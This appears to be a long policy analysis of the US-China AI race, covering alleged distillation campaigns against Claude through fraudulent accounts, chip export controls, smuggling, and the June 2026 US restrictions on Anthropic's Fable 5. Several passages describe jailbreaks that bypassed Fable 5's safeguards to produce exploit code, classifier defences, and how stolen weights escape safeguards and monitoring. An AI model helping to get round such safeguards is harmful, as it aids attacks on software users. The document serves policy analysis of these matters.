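The estimate applies to one company, assumes that distillation stops completely, and leaves out the new limits on rented chips, but it was reported in headlines as a warning that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Nine months is also barely more than the eight that CAISI had already measured for DeepSeek V4. The increase in the lag is more informative than the total, since DeepSeek's own staff apparently think that distillation saves them three to six months.

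### Routes other than distillation

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those that it derives from the United States. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied on American models would slow down too, while one that relied on its own talent and chips would keep going. A lag of six months is compatible with either.

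Published research is the easiest thing to copy. Z.ai built GLM-5 with a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Chinese developers publish a great deal, so they can build on each other's work, and no American restriction affects this. American companies publish less about their best models, so copying published research is less useful for reaching the frontier.

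An open-weight model helps a developer more than a paper does, because the developer can study it, retrain it or use it to produce training data. But the best American models are closed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140 on the ECI in August 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 had already reached 145. Leading Chinese companies probably learn more from one another's open models than from American ones.

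China also has skilled researchers. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, which trains many of the country's best computer scientists, and Lambert thinks the company uses compute much more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. Some researchers return to China after working at American companies. Lambert also reports that American data companies sell Chinese developers practice environments for reinforcement learning, possibly the same environments that American developers use.

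Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up. The thief would gain all the model's abilities at once, but would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one. Aschenbrenner feared this in 2024, and tilmanr and Schaeffer list espionage among China's routes. The accusations Anthropic and US agencies made in 2026 concern model outputs, which customers can collect without breaking in.

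### Distillation

A stronger model can help train a weaker one by supplying answers to imitate, writing out its reasoning step by step, grading the weaker model's attempts, or inventing practice tasks. AI companies regularly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model this way against its terms of service.

#### What companies and agencies have disclosed

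In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for each company:

- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
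- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, covering coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000. It collected Claude's reasoning, used Claude to grade answers, and asked for versions of politically sensitive answers that would satisfy Chinese censors.

The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek employees had collected outputs from American models, according to Particle News. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

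US agencies endorsed the accusation in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named the five companies above and StepFun. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The counts come from companies that want protection from Chinese competitors. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, calls Anthropic's figures allegations. Better detection may also explain part of the increase during 2026.

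Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that export controls do not cover distillation, so companies have to stop it themselves. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing on the order of millions of accounts a week.

#### What distillation can transfer

Developers copy little text compared with the amount they use in training. The agencies refer to "billions" of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion copied tokens would equal only about 0.35% of that. The copied text can still be valuable because developers use it late in training to teach particular skills, and good examples of long, complicated tasks are expensive to produce.

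Distillation works best for skills that show up in a model's answers, such as planning a coding project or using a search tool. It does not transfer the methods that produced those skills. Lambert points out that a company cannot distil practice environments, the systems for running them at scale, or the algorithms that combine them. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved through more environments, more varied tasks and more compute.

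Developers also cannot distill a model that an American company keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because there are no public outputs to collect. Safeguards that block dangerous answers may have a similar effect. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor results in cybersecurity support the distillation allegations. Such results would be expected if the model had learned from Claude's coding answers but had few examples of attacks to learn from, and equally if its developer had never tried to train this skill.

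#### How much it matters

Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that chip controls have failed. Chhabra said the United States could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation, instead of six to nine. By that estimate, distillation narrowed the American lead by roughly six to nine months, somewhat more than DeepSeek's researchers estimated for their own company.

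Lambert thinks distillation explains only a small part of how Chinese developers catch up. He gives most weight to release schedules, because Chinese developers keep improving their models during the months American companies spend testing theirs before release. He adds that Z.ai is very good at training models. He finds it odd that American companies ask the US government for help when they have been slow to fix a known weakness that lets customers extract a model's reasoning.

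Events since August count against part of this view. The Business Times quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Lambert had used Z.ai as his main example of a company that did not depend on distillation. The claim comes from a single anonymous source, however, and the model's size may also have caused difficulties.

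In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding objects more on policy grounds than over the size of the effect. He cites Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could harm American developers, many of whom use the technique. He also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books.

Benchmark trends cannot settle the dispute over distillation. Scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could be the cause, but followers also know which directions work and may concentrate on the skills that the index tests. SCSP warns that convergence does not show what caused it. On the ECI, the gap widened from about three points to nine during 2025, although the agencies say that distillation was under way throughout the year.

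Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could also undercut chip controls, since it lets developers acquire abilities without doing all the expensive research. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips too. These claims can both be true, because distillation reduces the need for compute without eliminating it. The coming months will show whether Chinese companies fall behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was American companies' crackdown on distillation or the United States' tighter limits on rented chips, because the two happened at the same time.

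### Whether China is racing to AGI

The leaders of some Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called it his company's goal in a 2024 interview and said that chip bans, not money, were the obstacle. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was superintelligence. The size of Chinese models suggests that these leaders mean it (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), although, like their American counterparts, they also have investors and recruits to impress.

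Government documents put more emphasis on using AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under the AI+ initiative for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, across industry, science, consumer goods and public services. A country could meet these adoption targets with models well short of AGI. The Politburo called in 2023 for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

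Some analysts conclude that Beijing is "not AGI-pilled", meaning that it does not take the prospect of AGI seriously. The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese developers therefore neglect the frontier, and cites Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as evidence. A government can also want both wide adoption and frontier models, since companies that adopt AI provide revenue for building better models.

Beijing does not appear to be in an all-out race. It has told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, which makes much more sense if it expects a long competition than if it expects AGI in 2028. The AI Futures Project had also seen no sign of a merged national AI project by mid-2026.

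If Chinese leaders are not yet racing to build AGI, the United States has more time than Anthropic's scenarios imply, and more to lose by convincing them to race. But their priorities could change quickly, and outsiders might not notice. Chinese companies are meanwhile building stronger models for their own reasons, and the government could use those models even if it had not set out to build AGI.

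## How much computing power the restrictions deny, and how soon

According to estimates from late 2026, the United States has six to nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Chinese developers probably get almost half of their computing power from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so the United States could widen the gap within months by cutting off those two sources. Its other restrictions take years to work, because they stop future purchases but leave China the chips and machines it already has.

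### How long each restriction takes

Cutting off access to rented chips takes effect soonest. The owner of a data centre can end a customer's access in a day, and the customer loses compute it was already using. The November 2026 rule gives operators a grace period until February 2027, but suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks paused loans for related projects.

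Governments also need time to write a rule. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad, after Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. That review and the end of the grace period are about six months apart.

A ban on selling chips works more slowly because it affects only Chinese companies' future chip purchases. A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so a ban starts to hold back new models after one to two and a half years. It starts to limit how widely companies can run their existing models somewhat sooner, since they don't have to train anything first.

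Equipment bans take the longest to reduce China's computing power, because Chinese factories keep the machines they have and a ban mainly affects the factories China would have built or upgraded. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, took four to five years to go from announcing a plant in Arizona to producing chips there. China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, and by about 2023 the lack of them was clearly limiting SMIC, its leading chipmaker. After chips are produced, developers must install them and train models on them, which adds a year or two to the delay.

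| Restriction | What China loses first | Approximate delay before its models suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Compute already in use | Months |
| Chips | The next purchases | 2 years |
| Memory and chip design software | Parts and tools for its own chips | 2 to 5 years |
| Chipmaking equipment | Future factories and upgrades | 5 years |

A shortage of memory can quickly limit AI chip production. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough memory.

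Loopholes lengthen all these delays. Chinese companies bought about 790,000 Nvidia chips that complied with the first controls, of October 2022, before BIS tightened them a year later, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Huawei also illicitly obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, McGuire writes. A Chinese model trained in 2025 could therefore provide little evidence of what the 2022 controls would have done if they had worked as intended.

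The differences in delay help answer a general objection to chip policy. Critics argue that if AGI is near, the policy comes too late, because companies have already built or ordered the chips that will matter. If AGI is far off, they argue, the benefits will go to the countries that use AI most, and it will hardly matter where the chips are made.

The objection that restrictions act too slowly is right about new factories but not about chip sales and rentals. A chip ban imposed in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027. An equipment ban from the same year would do so around 2030, which is too late if AI takes over AI research before then. The objection also treats using AI as separate from having chips, although a country needs chips to use AI widely. Finally, it ignores the years before 2035, when China is much less likely to catch up in chipmaking than it is afterwards, so controls could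 matter a great deal if AGI arrives in 2032.

### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop chip smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium Group considers closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental a precondition of either policy. The results, as multiples of Chinese compute, are:

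| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The strict policy doubles the gap from 6 to 12 in 2027. If the American total is the same under both policies, Chinese companies would have about 40% less compute that year under the strict policy than under the transactional one. This effect is unusually fast for an export control and comes mostly from taking away rented and smuggled chips.

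China's compute in 2030 depends at least as much on its own chip production as on American enforcement. Under the strict policy, fast growth in production would give China 3.4 times as much compute as slow growth. Equipment controls could affect that growth, since a ban imposed now would begin to limit Chinese output around the end of the decade. Enforcing the rules on rental and smuggling can widen the gap in 2027, but whether it stays wide until 2030 depends on how many chips China makes.

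Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and influence over technology policy keeps shifting within the White House. Meanwhile, China would keep working toward self-reliance.

Other estimates of the present gap are similar. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine. Nobody has a complete count of the smuggled and rented chips, so the difference between these estimates matters less than it seems.

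### What China makes for itself

McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans in December 2025. To avoid underestimating Huawei, he included a high case with twice as many chips as in his central one:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output, million chips | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei's output, central case | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei's output, high case | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
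| Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei makes 40% as many chips as Nvidia in 2027 but provides 2% as much computing power, because Nvidia's chips are much faster. In the central case, it provides 1% as much. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. SMIC makes Huawei's chips with a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

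McGuire favors controls, but his high case is generous to Huawei. A bigger limitation is that he compares two companies rather than two countries. Other companies also design AI chips, including Cambricon in China and Google and Amazon in the United States. His comparison also covers new production, while Rhodium Group's ratios cover all available compute, including American chips that China already has. This is why Huawei can make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia while China has about a sixth as much compute as the United States.

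McGuire expected the Ascend 960 to be Huawei's first chip better than the H200 and to arrive in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports Huawei's September 2026 announcement that a version for training models would arrive three quarters early. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, which limits how much a better design helps. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Huawei's newest chip in 2026 was still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

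Memory also remains a constraint. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that Chinese memory makers had a record 2026 but that none could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own high-bandwidth memory but does not say who makes it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Huawei's supply can grow or is limited and running down, which makes it hard to judge how likely Rhodium Group's fast-growth case is.

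### Rented and smuggled chips

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. In *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Russian-language ServerNews cites a forecast that the compute Chinese companies rent abroad would equal 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new American rule came three weeks after the forecast and puts much of that growth in doubt.

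The rentals alone would provide more compute than Huawei's 2026 output under McGuire's central case, in which Huawei produces 1 million chips that year. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. If that held for all 1 million chips, they would equal about 600,000 H100s.

#### Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to reports that Grunewald cites. Renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money against its Malaysian business, and reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

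When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The audit shows that even the manufacturer had trouble locating tens of thousands of its chips, but it does not prove that any were smuggled.

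On 23 November 2026, after the case became a scandal, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers who need a special licence for American goods. Rhodium Group writes that the department had reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its Bureau of Industry and Security, and held up the listing for months. In this case the delay came from enforcement, not from the time it takes to train a model.

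#### How much smuggling there is

Smugglers use several routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China. It finds that universities buy some of the chips and that others pass through Southeast Asia. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres had a total capacity of only a few hundred. Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to them, the company renting out the servers distributes drones, and its supplier belongs to a business that sells liquor online.

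Trade statistics give a rough check on such stories. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. This is partly because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

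The trade figures also include ordinary servers, which China is allowed to buy. Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers contain AI chips because the average price was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. The figures are good evidence of large-scale smuggling but don't give a precise count of chips.

Licensed sales have mattered much less. McGuire warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, just over 1% of that number. Withdrawing the licences, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, would therefore deny China little computing power now, though it would prevent larger sales later.

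### Whether one developer can gather enough chips

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the success of the controls depends on whether at least one Chinese laboratory can gather enough compute to match the best American ones. National totals may therefore be the wrong measure, because training a frontier model takes only part of a country's chips. China could have far less compute than the United States overall and still train one.

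CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, not counting chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, and CSIS thought China could match that and perhaps reach 300,000 to 500,000. These counts are now out of date, but CSIS's argument about later years still applies. If a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough.

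If CSIS is right, controls could become more effective as models grow, at least until China can make enough chips itself. This complicates the view that controls work best in their early years. CSIS's argument depends on developers continuing to scale up training, and a much more efficient training method would weaken it.

American compute is also divided among companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, compared with nine times for the two countries. If both laboratories had equally capable models, the American one's research might be 1.9 times as fast. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also cites the division of chips among many companies to explain why China could trail by only three to six months when America has five times the compute.

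The Chinese government could narrow this gap by pooling chips, though strict controls would limit how far. If America has nine times China's compute, a project using every AI chip available to China would match an American company with 11% of the American total. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario with slow production growth, America has 17 times China's compute, and the same project would match only a company with 6%.

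Complete pooling is unrealistic. It would leave Chinese companies with no chips to serve their customers, engineers would have to make Huawei and Nvidia chips work together, and many of the rented chips are abroad. But China would not need every chip. CSIS pointed to a national network begun in 2022 to pool computing power, and to reports that Chinese developers were already training models across several data centres.

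So far, the known data centres that run on Chinese chips are small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Chinese developers may be able to gather more computing power than Horinger has, since the best Chinese models may have used Nvidia chips elsewhere, and CSIS warns that China could hide large sites among aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity.

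Large licensed sales would make it much easier to gather chips in one place. If Nvidia had sold the 3 million H200s that McGuire feared it would, and four Chinese companies had split them equally, each could have built a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the end of 2025.

### Have controls sped up China's chip industry?

Chinese chipmakers' share of their domestic market rises whenever imports fall, even if local factories produce no more than before. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of AI server chips in China as Nvidia retreated. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast. Critics of controls can cite these forecasts, but Huawei could supply most of a Chinese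 market that is short of chips and still produce only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, but a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how many chips Huawei can have made. The shortages of 2026 suggest that Huawei has enough customers but needs better factories and more memory, both of which the equipment and memory controls restrict.

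Controls may also have pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example. But developers everywhere want to save compute, so some of these gains would have come anyway.

If strict enforcement caused Chinese chip production to grow quickly, and production would have grown slowly under the transactional policy, Rhodium Group's figures put the gap in 2030 at 5 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead only in the years before 2030. If enforcement had no effect on production, the 2030 gap would be 17 under the strict policy instead of 5 if production grew slowly, or 5 instead of 3 if it grew quickly. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could accept faster growth in Chinese production in exchange for a wider gap that year, while someone who expects AGI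 in 2035 would worry much more about that growth.

Some of the growth in Chinese production would have happened without the controls, since Beijing was subsidising chips before 2022. Demand for AI chips also rose everywhere after that year, which would have helped Huawei under any American policy. Nobody can separate the effects of subsidies and demand from the effect of the controls.

It is also unclear how much of the compute gap the controls explain, since Chinese companies spend less on AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese developers lack capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as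 American ones in 2025. If American companies pay what Chinese ones would pay without controls, they get about 6.4 times (4 × 1.6) as much new compute a year. Lifting the controls would then reduce the gap only to about 4 times.

McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend so little mainly because they can't buy enough good chips, and notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. If he is right, the controls explain much more of the gap than the higher price alone does. A large, lasting rise in Chinese spending after the United States relaxed its rules would support him, but the 40,000 H200s that have entered China are too few to test this, especially since Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

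## What a rival gains from access as models grow more capable

When a restriction withholds a model from a rival, the rival loses the advantage that model has over the best one it can get elsewhere. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, so for some kinds of work that advantage is small. For others, such as finding flaws in software, the withheld model could give the rival an ability it would otherwise lack.

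It also matters what kind of access the rival has. The table shows roughly what each kind adds as models improve:

| What the model can do | Use on the developer's servers | Its weights | Chips to run many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist skilled workers | Faster work by people who already have the skill | Privacy, and no risk of a cutoff | An assistant for every skilled worker |
| Do expert work alone | Expert results without experts, under the developer's watch | The same results without safeguards or monitoring | Much more expert work at once |
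| Conduct AI research | Help in building the next model, if the developer sells it | A research staff, and a base for the next model | Faster progress |

### Models that assist skilled workers

Suppose an American assistant makes software engineers 30% faster and the best Chinese one makes them 20% faster. If a Chinese company with 1,000 engineers loses access to the American assistant and switches to the Chinese one, it goes from doing the work of 1,300 engineers to doing the work of 1,200. That is a drop of about 8%, but the company can still build the same things.

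Holding the weights would let the company adapt the assistant and keep its data private, but Chinese open-weight models already offer both. Extra chips also have limited value, because each assistant needs a person to direct it, and more copies add little once every engineer has one.

### Models that do expert work alone

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the model could find more than 10,000 flaws in networks thought to be highly secure.

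Anyone who knows about a flaw can either repair it or exploit it. Anthropic therefore held the model back from the public and offered it first through its Project Glasswing programme, whose members could use it to check their own software. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times their monthly average for that year. These repairs are better evidence of a benefit than the 10,000 flaws found, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. An organisation with old, custom-built software would probably repair flaws much more slowly.

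Glasswing partners had a head start of about two months before Anthropic publicly released a model of similar ability. Their head start over Chinese developers is longer. Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in the British and American cyber tests, and scaling01 expected no Chinese model to match Mythos Preview until about 11 months after its release.

A rival that uses such a model on the developer's servers gains a new ability, but the developer can watch how the rival uses it and interfere. Anthropic's public version, Fable 5, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for an attack. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Users sometimes get around safeguards with unusual prompts, called jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour, while a "universal" jailbreak would unblock a whole class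 of dangerous behaviours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks someone eventually will.

A rival with the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and no company could see its requests or cut off its access. Chips also matter much more than for assistants, because each copy can examine a different program without waiting for a person, so ten times as many chips can search about ten times as much software.

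Chinese officials seem to see the danger similarly. They worry that Washington might use Mythos against China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. Withholding such a model therefore denies China an ability and also gives it a strong reason to develop its own.

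### Models that conduct AI research

No model can yet do AI research without people, so we can only infer what a rival would gain from access to one. A rival with an ordinary account would get help from such a model in building its own next model. It would still need its own chips to run experiments, and the developer might notice what it was working on. The developer might also refuse to sell the model to anyone, since each customer could use it to build a competitor.

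If a model could do AI research, its stolen weights would be worth more than those of any earlier model, because the thief could use it to help develop a better one. A stolen model's ability to find software flaws, by contrast, loses value as defenders fix those flaws.

How fast a rival advances after stealing a model depends on its chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If both used the same AI model to do research, the Chinese laboratory could run only 29% as many copies, with 29% as much compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, its software would improve 29% as fast. In a year when the American laboratory gained 42 points on a capability index, the Chinese one would gain 12, unless it stole or copied again. Chip controls would therefore limit the damage from a theft but not undo it.

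### The American limits of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict foreign access to hosted models. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers could show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

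#### What the order did

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a News Times (2026) report based on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

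Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic was not selling Claude in China before the restriction, so Chinese developers lost only the access they could get through fraudulent accounts or other indirect routes. Customers in allied countries lost access they had paid for.

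#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department regularly uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

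The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department require licences when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The reported abilities of Anthropic's models gave the department some factual basis for that worry. But the order covered every foreign national, even though the regulation applies only to specific countries.

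The order also conflicted with the department's long-standing view that using software over a network is not an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a prompt releases anything, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

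The department could reply that access amounts to release because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

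#### Why the government lifted the limits

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, withholding Fable 5 did not deny China anything the Amazon researchers had obtained from it. Anthropic is describing its own product, but it names the other models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check its account.

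On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks.

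#### What officials said afterwards

Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Jacob Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

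Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to.

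Kessler pointed to the department's testing office, CAISI, when asked who had carried out the evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Unless the government publishes its evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a larger danger than the Amazon report showed.

Kessler expected more rules on frontier models and said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited its late June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

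### Restrictions based on ownership

AI companies can also refuse customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by organisations based in China or another country where it does not offer its models. The ban applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

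An ownership rule is much easier to enforce than the June order, because a company can check a business customer's owners before signing a contract but usually does not know the citizenship of each person typing a prompt. It also affects fewer allies. A French engineer at a French company would pass Anthropic's test but lost access in June. However, an ownership rule does little against customers who lie, as the fraudulent accounts used for distillation show.

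### China's limits on its own models

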